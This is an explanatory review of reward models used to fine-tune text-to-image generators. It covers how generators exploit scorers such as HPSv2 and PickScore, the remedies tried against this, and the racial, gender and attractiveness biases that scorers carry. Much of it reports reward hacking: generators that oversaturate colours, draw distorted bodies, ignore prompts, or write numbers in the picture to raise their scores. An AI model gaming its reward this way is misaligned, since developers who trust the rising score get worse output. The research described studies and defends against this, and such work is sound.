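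Training a generator takes far more computation than training the scorer. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in under an hour on eight GPUs. *Flow-OPD* (2026) reports that a Flow-GRPO run on several rewards, including PickScore, took about 50 hours on 32 newer GPUs.

### Rewards in current use

Published research still relies heavily on the scorers from 2023, as training targets in some papers and as independent checks in others. *Flow-OPD* divides training between GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore in a 3:1:1 ratio, makes 24 images per group, and in one version adds DeQA's quality score to the reward. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a newer nine-billion-parameter generator from the FLUX family. It tracks PickScore, HPSv2 and the plain CLIP score to check that training on GenEval2 doesn't damage other abilities.

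Developers of released generators can be less specific about their reward models. Qwen (2025), the team at Alibaba behind Qwen-Image, describes two stages of preference training. In the first and larger stage, annotators pick the best and worst of several images made from the same prompt, and the generator learns directly from these pairs through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The DPO loss falls when the generator's predictions improve more on the preferred image than on the rejected one, with improvement measured against a frozen copy of the generator. This stage has no scorer for the generator to exploit, but the annotators' taste still influences what it learns. The second stage uses GRPO with a reward model and a drift penalty. Qwen gives the algorithm in full but doesn't name the reward model or say who rated its training data.

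Researchers are also moving away from CLIP as a scorer. *HPSv3* (2025), the successor to HPSv2, uses a vision-language model instead. Black and colleagues, at least, had used one earlier. They had the vision-language model LLaVA describe each generated image and rewarded the generator when the description resembled the prompt. Such a model may check the details of a prompt better than a contrastive encoder, although some vision-language judges did no better in Delisle and Perona's test. A reward model trained on human choices reflects the raters' priorities, whatever network it uses.

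*Personalize at Test Time* questions the use of a single score for everyone. It fits a separate reward to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users and tests it on 50 of that person's choices held out from training. Such a reward could serve someone whose taste differs from the average, but it needs many choices from each person, and the experiment used only the users who had made the most.

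## How generators exploit the score

When researchers trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward, its score kept rising, but after about 160 steps the colours in its pictures became harsh and oversaturated. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as reward hacking, in which a generator's score rises while what the score was meant to measure gets worse. Other teams have found the same pattern with other generators, rewards and training methods, though the damage depends partly on the reward.

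### Four rewards on one generator

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek that both reads and generates images. (This is Yunqi Hong, not the Rachel Hong who audited DataComp.) They did four runs, each with a different reward: HPS; the object detector Grounding DINO; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and HPS combined with the detector. They planned about 3,000 steps for each run and tracked eight scorers during training.

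| Reward | What rose | What fell | How the images changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Correct objects, match to the prompt | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Its own score | HPS, aesthetic score, technical quality | Simpler scenes built around the objects |
| ORM | Its own score | HPS, aesthetic score, technical quality | Simpler scenes built around the objects |

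The team plotted only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because the measurements began to collapse soon afterwards. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated. Scores from PickScore and two vision-language scorers did not rise consistently under any reward.

In all four runs, the generator drew distorted images that received high scores. The distortions, which the paper calls artifacts, included warped tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

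Grades from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, are more mixed. Training the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on HPS raised its grade for realism from 0.36 to 0.45 and for consistency with the prompt from 0.24 to 0.30. For the seven-billion version, realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency from 0.43 to 0.42, while the grade for looks rose from 0.55 to 0.65. A weak generator may gain enough from such a reward to outweigh the new faults, which can do more damage to a better one.

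### Do scorers notice distorted objects?

Hong and colleagues then tested the scorers on 202 pairs of images they had collected, each with one clean and one distorted picture for the same prompt. They checked which picture each scorer rated higher, counting a tie as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy | Average advantage of the clean image |
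|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The last column, calculated from the counts, shows the average advantage the clean image would get in training. Suppose GRPO samples one clean and one distorted image for a prompt. The higher-scoring image gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap between their scores, and a tie gives both zero. For HPS, the clean image's average advantage is $(108-94)/202\approx0.07$.

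When a scorer's accuracy is this close to 0.5, training reinforces distorted images almost as often as clean ones. If a change to the generator makes colours more vivid but also adds an extra arm, HPS raises the score for the colours and barely lowers it for the arm. Guessing on 202 pairs would usually give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57, so HPS can't be distinguished from guessing here. The aesthetic predictor falls just below that range, so training on it could even slightly favour distorted images.

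Grounding DINO and ORM have a different weakness, which is that they give both images the same score in more than 70% of the pairs. Once the detector has found a tennis racket, a bent one can score as highly as a straight one. When the two scores differ, they are right about three-quarters of the time. ImageReward does better, perhaps because its annotators graded fidelity and marked distorted bodies.

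ArtifactReward is the team's own scorer. It asks Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

The team improved the question with a program that collected images the model had misjudged, had a model explain the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. The process used only about 200 labelled images. The paper describes no split between the images used to tune the question and those used to test it, so accuracy on new images could be lower than 0.80.

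### Sameness, ignored prompts and written words

A generator can also raise its score by producing the same kind of picture for every request. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1, a CLIP-based scorer, as the reward. To measure variety, they wrote 3,200 prompts that specify different faces, art styles, layouts and photographic tones. The table shows results for two training methods, and for one of them with CLIP's similarity score added to the reward.

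| Measure | Before training | DanceGRPO, HPS | Flow-GRPO, HPS | Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.703 | 1.744 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| Sameness of faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.276 |
| Coverage of art styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
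| Spread of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.506 |
| Variation in tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.316 |

Training with Flow-GRPO and HPS as the only reward cut coverage of art styles by three quarters. The trained generators drew nearly identical faces for prompts about different people and ignored requests for black-and-white pictures. Because every prompt specifies the variation to show, the loss of variety here is largely a failure to follow the prompt. GenEval scores also fell.

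ImageReward rose slightly in the same Flow-GRPO run. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, and its PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetic scores also rose, even though its pictures were oversaturated and its prompt-following score fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Gains on other preference scorers, such as those in the Flow-Map GRPO experiment, are therefore weak evidence that a generator has avoided reward hacking.

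Some well-known early examples involved scores other than a contrastive encoder's match between image and prompt. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, a 2025 paper, uses the terms "semantic collapse" and "diversity collapse" for unrecognisable content and lost variety, and traces both to the work on DDPO and DRaFT. Both methods had been used with LAION's aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, so training on it alone does not reward a generator for following the prompt.

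In an experiment by Black and colleagues, a generator asked for a certain number of animals learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of drawing that many. The reward came from LLaVA's descriptions of the images, not from CLIP. A CLIP-based reward should be open to the same trick, since written words that repeat the caption raise CLIP's score.

### Why high scores stop meaning good pictures

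A scorer learns from a limited set of images and can be badly wrong about images unlike them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation moves a model's outputs into regions that the scorer's training data barely covered. Early in training, a higher score usually goes with a better picture, but the generator later makes pictures for which nobody has checked whether this still holds.

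Suppose people's liking for colour saturation $s$ follows $2s-s^2$, which is highest at $s=1$. A scorer learns from images with saturation between 0 and 0.8, and the best straight line through that data is about $1.2s+0.11$. The line is never off by more than 0.11 in that range, so the scorer would do well on held-out images from it. At $s=2$, people like the picture no more than a grey one, but the line predicts 2.5. A generator trained on this score would keep adding colour. Real scorers aren't straight lines, but they also have little data that far out to correct their errors.

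Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, propose a more specific explanation. They compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image greatly alter a classifier's output. If a scorer's values have narrow peaks, training can find a small change that raises the score without improving the picture. They measure this sharpness as the gap between an image's score and the lowest score among its near neighbours:

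$$S=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[r(x)-\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\Bigr]$$

While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, they found that sharpness correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because any two quantities that drift steadily during a training run will be correlated. PickScore and ImageReward, used here as stand-ins for human judgment, also have faults of their own.

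Sharp peaks in the score can't explain oversaturation, because it is a large, visible change, and slightly altering an oversaturated picture leaves it oversaturated. The scorer seems to have a broad bias toward such pictures, and training methods that never use its gradient can exploit that bias just as well.

### Holding the generator back

The usual defence is a penalty for drifting from the original generator. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of this penalty by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, whose reward comes from an object detector rather than a contrastive encoder. They checked the images with HPSv3 and a measure of variety.

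| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No drift penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Drift penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The ordinary penalty protected quality and variety but reduced the gain on GenEval considerably. It can also limit how well a generator learns something new. In another test, the team trained a generator on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked it for ten. It succeeded 1% of the time before training, 28% after training without a penalty, and 9% after training with a strong one.

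A drift penalty limits how far a mistaken score can shift the generator, but it doesn't correct the score. If the scorer ranks the worse of two images higher, training still shifts the generator towards that image, though less than it would without the penalty. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) adds that the penalty acts only on images the generator still produces, so it can't bring back a style that has disappeared from the output.

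GARDO applies the penalty to only about 10% of the images. It ranks each image in a batch by the reward and by two other scorers, and penalises those that rank much higher on the reward than on the others. It also gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group, and from time to time it updates the penalty's point of comparison, replacing the original generator with a recent copy. These changes kept the full GenEval gain and nearly all of the quality. However, the two other scorers are ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, and the aesthetic predictor rated the distorted image higher in 118 of Hong's 202 pairs, so GARDO may overlook distorted objects.

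Developers can also stop training early. For its comparison pictures, *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) took the DDPO and DRaFT images from the last saved version before "significant collapse". Stopping early takes little effort and works well enough when the gains come before the damage. But the rising reward doesn't show when to stop, so someone has to look at the pictures or run a separate test. In the HPSv2 run, that check would have been needed within 160 steps.

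### Changing the reward

Adding a second reward helps when it penalizes faults that the first one does not. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, adding CLIP raised Flow-GRPO's GenEval score from 0.517 to 0.636, close to the original 0.663, but restored only part of the lost variety. With DanceGRPO, CLIP similarity ended at 0.286, slightly lower than without CLIP in the reward. Wang and colleagues found that the same pair of rewards reduced oversaturation but did not remove it.

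Combining HPS and Grounding DINO can still leave objects distorted because, in the paired test, each gives the clean image an average advantage close to zero. Extra rewards can also slow training. When He and colleagues gave 80% of the weight to readable text and 10% each to the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, the generator took much longer to learn to write text.

**Smoothing the score.** Kim and Sim use the lowest score among slight variations of an image instead of the image's own score. Suppose picture A scores 0.30 but a tiny change lowers this to 0.22, while picture B scores 0.28 and no tiny change lowers it below 0.27. Ordinary training favours A, but smoothed training favours B. In practice, the program changes the image slightly in the direction that lowers its score fastest and trains on the resulting score. It does the same with the generator's weights.

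Under the AlignProp training method, ordinary training on HPSv2 lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, while smoothed training raised it to 21.53. Smoothed training also raised HPSv2.1 more, to 32.0 rather than 24.9. The gains were much smaller on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where PickScore was at most 0.2 higher than after ordinary training. Most of the evidence comes from other preference scores, which can rise while pictures get worse, and the human study had only 17 participants.

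**Correcting a known bias.** Chen and colleagues found that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowers the HPS score of a glossy picture, so they learned a correction to the prompt's embedding and trained the generator on the corrected score. This addresses the broad bias that smoothing leaves in place. Coverage of art styles rose to 0.253, higher than before training, and GenEval ended at 0.636. HPS still rose to 0.343, less than with the uncorrected reward, which is consistent with part of the usual gain coming from gloss.

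**Comparing images in pairs.** Pref-GRPO replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it beats according to a vision-language judge. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which amplifies tiny score differences. Their method raised FLUX.1-dev's prompt-following score from 61.3 to 69.5, with no visible oversaturation or darkening. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded this test and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 83% of 400 sample judgments.

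Amplified differences can't be the whole explanation, though, because win rates still amplify tiny gaps. In a group of eight images without ties, the best one always has a win rate of 1 and an advantage of 1.53, whether it leads by 0.0002 or 0.2. Win rates do remove the extra credit that raw scores give an extreme score, where an image far ahead of seven equal ones has an advantage of 2.65. In the text-writing experiment by He and colleagues, leaving out the division raised HPSv3 only from 8.11 to 8.32, still well below the 9.70 before training.

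A further experiment separated the effect of using win rates from the effect of the new judge. When Wang's team converted the scores of UnifiedReward, a vision-language scorer, into win rates, the pictures darkened much less, but the prompt-following score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. Most of the remaining gain, up to 69.5, came with the switch to a judge that compares two images directly. With eight images per group, these comparisons took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3.

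**Penalising artifacts.** Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of their rewards. For the seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, adding it to HPS raised GPT-4o's grade for realism from 0.47 to 0.66, compared with 0.55 before training. The grade for looks fell from 0.65 to 0.58, partly because the colours became less vivid. ArtifactReward is the most direct remedy for distorted objects, and it worked with all the rewards they tried. However, both the reward and the grader are vision-language models, so they could miss the same flaws, which human raters would notice.

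### Are newer judges harder to exploit?

Generators exploit newer reward models differently, and the evidence that they exploit them less is mixed. Training with UnifiedReward pushed FLUX.1-dev towards unnaturally dark pictures, but the damage appeared later and more gradually than with HPSv2. It also raised the prompt-following score from 61.3 to 63.6, while HPSv2 lowered it.

Generators can also exploit HPSv3, a vision-language scorer. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in *AutoRubric-T2I*. After 500 training steps, a prompt for only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball produced an image that also contained a person, and the image still scored highly. On short prompts in one test of prompt following, training on HPSv3 lowered the result from 61.0 to 58.8, while training on PickScore, an older contrastive scorer, left it at 61.0. On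 another test, both rewards improved the generator by similar amounts. Replacing CLIP with a vision-language model is evidently not enough to prevent exploitation if the new model still learns to give one overall score from people's choices.

Kao and colleagues break the judgment into written criteria instead. A vision-language model looks at 256 pairs of images that people have compared, explains each choice, and turns the reasons into yes-or-no criteria. A judge scores both images on every criterion, and a regression keeps the criteria that best predict people's choices. The program then studies the pairs it still gets wrong and writes new criteria for them. The final reward is

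$$R(x,y)=\sum_j w_j\,P(\text{yes}\mid r_j,x,y)$$

where $r_j$ is a criterion, $w_j$ its weight, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the image.

Without the written criteria, the small judge Qwen3-VL-8B rated images as tied so often that it picked the right one in only 26.5% of the comparisons in a preference test. With them it reached 62.5%, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. A generator trained on the criteria also did better than one trained on HPSv3 in both prompt-following tests. When thirty people chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts, they picked the one from the criteria-trained generator 44.8% of the time, where chance would give 25%. These human choices are better evidence than another automatic score, but 20 prompts is a small sample, and a generator could still learn to satisfy the written criteria while getting worse at something they leave out.

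## Social bias in reward scores and in the images they produce

Optimising a picture for a higher score can change who appears in it as well as how polished it looks. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used several scorers to improve pictures of people and compared each picture before and after. With PickScore as the reward, pictures of women became sexual much more often than pictures of men. With HPS or ImageReward, most pictures of Black people turned into pictures that a classifier labelled White. (Salma Abdel Magid also led the 2024 audit that found abuse material in the Pick-a-Pic data.)

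### Sexual content nobody asked for

The team used ReNO to adjust each picture's starting noise over 100 rounds. They tested three one-step generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. The prompts combined two genders, six races and 35 everyday situations, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike".

The team measured sexual content in two ways. A safety classifier graded each picture as neutral, low, medium or high, and the team flagged any picture graded above neutral. A second program measured how much of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin.

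PickScore raised the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. It also increased bare skin 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The largest rise in flagged pictures for any pair of scorer and generator was 25 points, with PickScore and PixArt-α. ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor also raised the share more for women than for men, but only with SD-Turbo.

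Safety classifiers often flag harmless pictures of women, as Leu and colleagues found with LAION's detector. Comparing each picture with its earlier version removes false alarms that occur in both versions. The comparison doesn't help if the classifier reacts more strongly to skin on a woman than to the same amount on a man. The skin measure is useful here because it involves no judgment about what is sexual, and it shows nearly the same gap.

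Any strong optimisation might distort pictures of people, whatever the reward. To check this, the team included a control called Incompression, a fixed formula that nobody trained on any data. It works in three steps:

1. The program turns the picture grey and cuts it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as the JPEG format does.
2. It breaks each block down into a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine.
3. It calculates roughly what share of the fine patterns are stronger than a small threshold.

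The paper's main text describes the control as rewarding more fine detail, but the formula in its supplement rewards less. Either way, the control wasn't trained on captions or human choices. PickScore raised both measures of sexual content more than any other reward, so adjusting the noise can't fully explain the increase. The team acknowledges that the control may not be perfectly neutral. A reward for less detail, for example, might favour smooth skin over patterned clothes.

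### Changes of race and gender

In a second experiment, the prompts named an occupation but no race or gender, as in "photo of a doctor". Generators produce a narrow range of people for such prompts, so the team first searched for starting noise that produced, say, a Black woman as the doctor, and then applied ReNO with the neutral prompt. The team labeled the person in each image before and after ReNO by comparing the image's CLIP embedding with average embeddings for eight groups in the Chicago Face Database.

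Among pictures first labelled as Asian, Black or Latino, 89.2% ended up labelled White with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with plain CLIP. For pictures first labelled Black, the figure was above 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. Pictures first labelled White nearly always kept that label. More than 39% of the pictures first labelled as women ended up labelled as men with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

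The setup probably makes such changes easier. The team searched for up to 400 rounds to find noise that made the generator produce an atypical doctor, and almost any further adjustment might bring the usual one back. But when the team ran ReNO in reverse, to lower the score, people mostly kept their original race, so the direction of the reward matters. The differences between rewards are less certain because ReNO multiplies each score by a different weight (5 for HPS, 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP), and these weights may not give the rewards equal influence.

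The labels are another weakness. A CLIP model assigns them by comparing generated scenes with studio portraits, so a change in lighting or style could alter a label without altering the person. The team considered labelling skin tone instead but found it too sensitive to lighting.

### Scores for matched pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues also looked for bias in the scores themselves, using three counterfactual image sets. These contain groups of pictures made to differ only in the apparent race or gender of the person shown. For each scorer, dataset and prompt, they fitted the regression

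$$s=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{race}+\beta_2\,\text{gender}+\beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})+\epsilon$$

where $s$ is the score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a scorer ignored who was in the picture, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ would all be near zero. The scorers were PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether the picture shows the text and uses the probability of "yes".

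Occupations produced the largest gender gaps. In CausalFace, a set of faces with little context, an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the widest gaps named an occupation, though this would be less striking if most of the prompts tested named occupations. Women's faces tended to score higher for occupations in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts mostly women, and men's faces for those with mostly men.

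An ideal contrastive encoder would do the same. Suppose nine in ten photographs captioned "nurse" show a woman, while photographs overall are evenly split. On the log-ratio reading, a woman's face should score higher than a man's for "a photo of a nurse" by

$$\log\frac{0.9/0.5}{0.1/0.5}=\log 9\approx2.2$$

or 0.022 in cosine at CLIP's usual multiplier of 100. When the picture also shows scrubs and a hospital ward, gender adds less information and the gap should shrink. The gaps were indeed smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, a set whose pictures show people at work.

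The gender makeup of each occupation can't fully explain the bias. The scorers rated men's faces higher for a substantial number of mostly female occupations, but they showed no similar pattern for women's faces in mostly male ones.

To study race, the team ranked the pictures in each matched group by score. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". Both seem to score a picture higher for showing a White person, whatever the text says. VQAScore ranked White people above Black people for flattering words and below them for unflattering ones, which looks more like an association between race and character. CLIP generally ranked Black people last.

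The pictures in a set sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, so a small gap for a single prompt means little. The patterns that recur across all three sets are better evidence.

### Raters and attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first studied human judgments, which are used to train scorers. They had 47 participants each rank 20 sets of four faces and told them that all the images were AI-generated, but half were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their own "aesthetic preference". All participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

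The analysis compared only the real photographs in each set, which should be about equally realistic. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive under both the fidelity instruction ($p=0.0018$) and the aesthetic instruction ($p=0.0006$). The effect was larger under the aesthetic instruction ($p=0.028$).

That last result is fragile because it comes from a one-sided test on 47 people split into two groups. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual cutoff. The participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have rated a face as attractive because they had already ranked it first.

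The researchers then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard. Sites such as LMArena show users pairs of images from different generators and turn their choices into Elo ratings. In the simulation, real photographs with an average attractiveness rating of 34.1 competed against generated faces averaging 67.9. Over 10,000 runs, the generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, averaging 63.5 against 53.7, they led by only 12 Elo points.

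These matchups are deliberately one-sided, and the gap in attractiveness is much wider in the first than in the second. They show that a generator could rank higher on a leaderboard by producing more attractive faces, but they don't show how inaccurate any existing ranking is.

### Forty edited features

To test whether scorers have the same bias, the team edited 100 photographs, changing one facial feature at a time, such as hair colour or eye width. Editing 40 features at four strengths produced 16,000 images. The team then correlated edit strength with the score for "a photo of a face".

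| Scorer | Feature with the strongest correlation | Correlation for "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS, another preference scorer | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | Blond hair (0.37) | Not in the top five |
| CLIP | Heavy make-up (−0.33) | Not in the top five |

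An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also make it younger or the image cleaner. PickScore had a correlation of 0.56 with "young". Real photographs avoid this problem, and HPSv3's scores for them still had a correlation of 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels in each of two collections. In a regression on all 40 features of the real photographs, "attractive" was the best predictor of HPSv3's score.

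More detailed captions usually weakened the effect. When a language model wrote a caption for each image, the effect disappeared for ImageReward but remained for the other four preference scorers.

### When the score overrides the prompt

Optimising images for a reward score can push them away from what the prompt asks for. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO with HPSv2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and measured the results with a model trained to predict attractiveness from 0 to 1. After 20 rounds of optimisation, the average predicted attractiveness had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1's score depends on the prompt, but its general bias towards attractive faces outweighed the effect of the word "unattractive".

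A smaller run with 300 pictures also changed some people's gender and age. Sixty-one men became women, three women became men, and nearly everyone who changed age group became younger. A classifier labelled all 300 people White before and after, so this run could not test for changes of race.

The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with AlignProp, and a small face generator on PickScore with DRaFT. Over three passes through the training data, faces from both generators became more attractive, younger and more often female. The face generator also turned many non-White faces White. Noise optimisation alone therefore doesn't explain these changes. However, neither generator is recent, and the attractiveness predictor is right only 81% of the time on a yes-or-no test.

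### From human choices to video

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces bias from human choices to the scorers trained on them, and then to a video generator. The prompts describe a "person" doing one of 42 things, such as baking, fishing or studying.

When choosing between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman, raters in HPDv2, the data behind HPSv2.0, preferred the man for 18 of the 26 activities with enough examples. In Pick-a-Pic, raters preferred the woman for 11 of 18. These splits are weak evidence of a gender preference, because coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and 48% of the time for Pick-a-Pic.

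To test the scorers, they generated matched pictures of men and women with FLUX and scored them against prompts that didn't mention gender. They then used three of the scorers to fine-tune a video generator derived from VideoCrafter-2. For comparison, they also trained two scorers, one to always prefer the man and one to always prefer the woman.

| Scorer | Average score for men minus women, in standard deviations | Men in the videos after training |
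|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 90% |
| CLIP | −0.07 | Not tested |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | 1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

In every tested case, the generator shifted in the direction of the scorer's preference, but the size of the shift did not match the size of the preference. HPSv2.1 only slightly prefers women, yet it moved the generator further toward them than the scorer built for that purpose. Its average on FLUX pictures must be missing something that mattered in training, perhaps a preference for the kind of face that the video generator gives women.

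On average, HPSv2.1 and PickScore don't differ reliably from plain CLIP in this test ($p=0.62$ and $0.41$), so their slight preference for women may come from the encoder rather than raters. Training the generator on CLIP alone would have helped settle this.

White people appear to have remained about as dominant in the videos after training, although Cai and colleagues report that HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 made them less over-represented, measured against an equal split between seven groups. The published figures put some groups more than 20 points below an equal share, which is impossible when that share is 14.3%. The figures add up only if the comparison was with an equal split among the groups that appeared, and the number of those groups varied between models. On this reading, the 420 videos showed a White person 374 times before training, 364 times after training on HPSv2.0, 390 times with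 HPSv2.1 and 371 times with PickScore. Black and East Asian people, already rare, disappeared from the videos with either version of HPS.

The study's results also differ from those of Abdel Magid and colleagues on how HPS scores race. In its FLUX pictures, both versions of HPS favoured White people slightly less than CLIP did, and less than an equal split would imply. The two studies used different pictures, prompts and racial categories, so a scorer's racial ranking on one set of images may not hold on another.

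### Encoder, raters, images and optimiser

Most preference scorers start from an encoder that has learned social biases from its image-text pairs, as *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) explains. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) reports association tests in which CLIP's image embeddings linked careers with men, while its text embeddings showed different biases, about science and race.

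*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) gives more direct evidence by optimising images to match a text according to CLIP, without preference data. A second CLIP model labelled all 100 images for the prompt "A successful student in university" as men. Some images for other prompts contained partial nudity. Raters therefore can't be the only source of either bias, although the second model may share the first one's associations.

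Preference training doesn't make every bias worse. *MJ-Bench* (2024) measured how evenly scorers treat demographic groups, and plain CLIP did worse than the preference-trained scorers PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward.

A preference for attractive people is the clearest case of a bias that raters add. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started as CLIP models, and attractiveness became the strongest correlate of their scores only after preference training. The experiment with real photographs, which involved no scorer or generator, found the same preference in people. The effect is weaker in ImageReward, whose instructions to annotators put less weight on personal taste. That is consistent with raters being the source, but ImageReward also has a different network and grading procedure, so the weaker effect can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

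Mannering and colleagues use LAION's aesthetic predictor as a control not trained on human preferences, but Schuhmann fitted it to people's ratings. It shows no clear attractiveness effect, which suggests that training a scorer on ratings doesn't always produce this bias.

Raters can choose only among the images they see. In the earlier audit of Pick-a-Pic by Abdel Magid and colleagues, the prompt "Japanese redhead woman" had produced an image of a naked person. Kirstain and colleagues, who built Pick-a-Pic, also warned that sexual images might bias the data. The dataset is therefore a plausible source of PickScore's effect on women.

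The audit can't confirm this, however, because it covered only the preferred images and, for ties, one image chosen at random. PickScore learns to favour nudity if users pick the more sexual image of a pair more often than the less sexual one, and testing that requires the rejected images too. Pairs in which both images are equally sexual teach it little about nudity. The same problem affects Cai and colleagues' finding that White people appear in 43% of the preferred images in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. Without the share among rejected images, these figures may reflect only what the generators produced, not what users preferred.

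An optimiser can turn a small difference in scores into a large change in output, but it starts from the generator's existing behaviour. When Abdel Magid and colleagues prompted a generator with the names of professions, only about 30% of the images showed women. Generators typically exaggerate the skew in their training data, according to *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). The guidance scale sets how strongly the prompt steers the image. Changing it alters the mix of people shown even without a reward, so a fair comparison of rewards has to keep it fixed.

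### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to change the questions raters answer. In Mannering and colleagues' experiment, asking about fidelity reduced the attractiveness effect but did not remove it. They also suggest having raters judge several qualities separately, as ImageReward's annotators did.

For existing scorers, they propose subtracting the effect of attractiveness afterwards. With $A$ for a face's predicted attractiveness, the corrected score is

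$$\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1$$

They choose $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ so that $\hat S$ carries as little information about $A$ as possible while staying close to the original score. They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on 9,000 others. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. After correction, the correlation was 0.11 or lower for all the scorers and generators they tried.

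The same predictor supplied $A$ for both the correction and the test, so any bias it misses would remain in the scores. The researchers did not train a generator on the corrected score, and such a generator might exploit the predictor's mistakes. A developer would also have to switch the correction off for prompts that ask for an attractive face.

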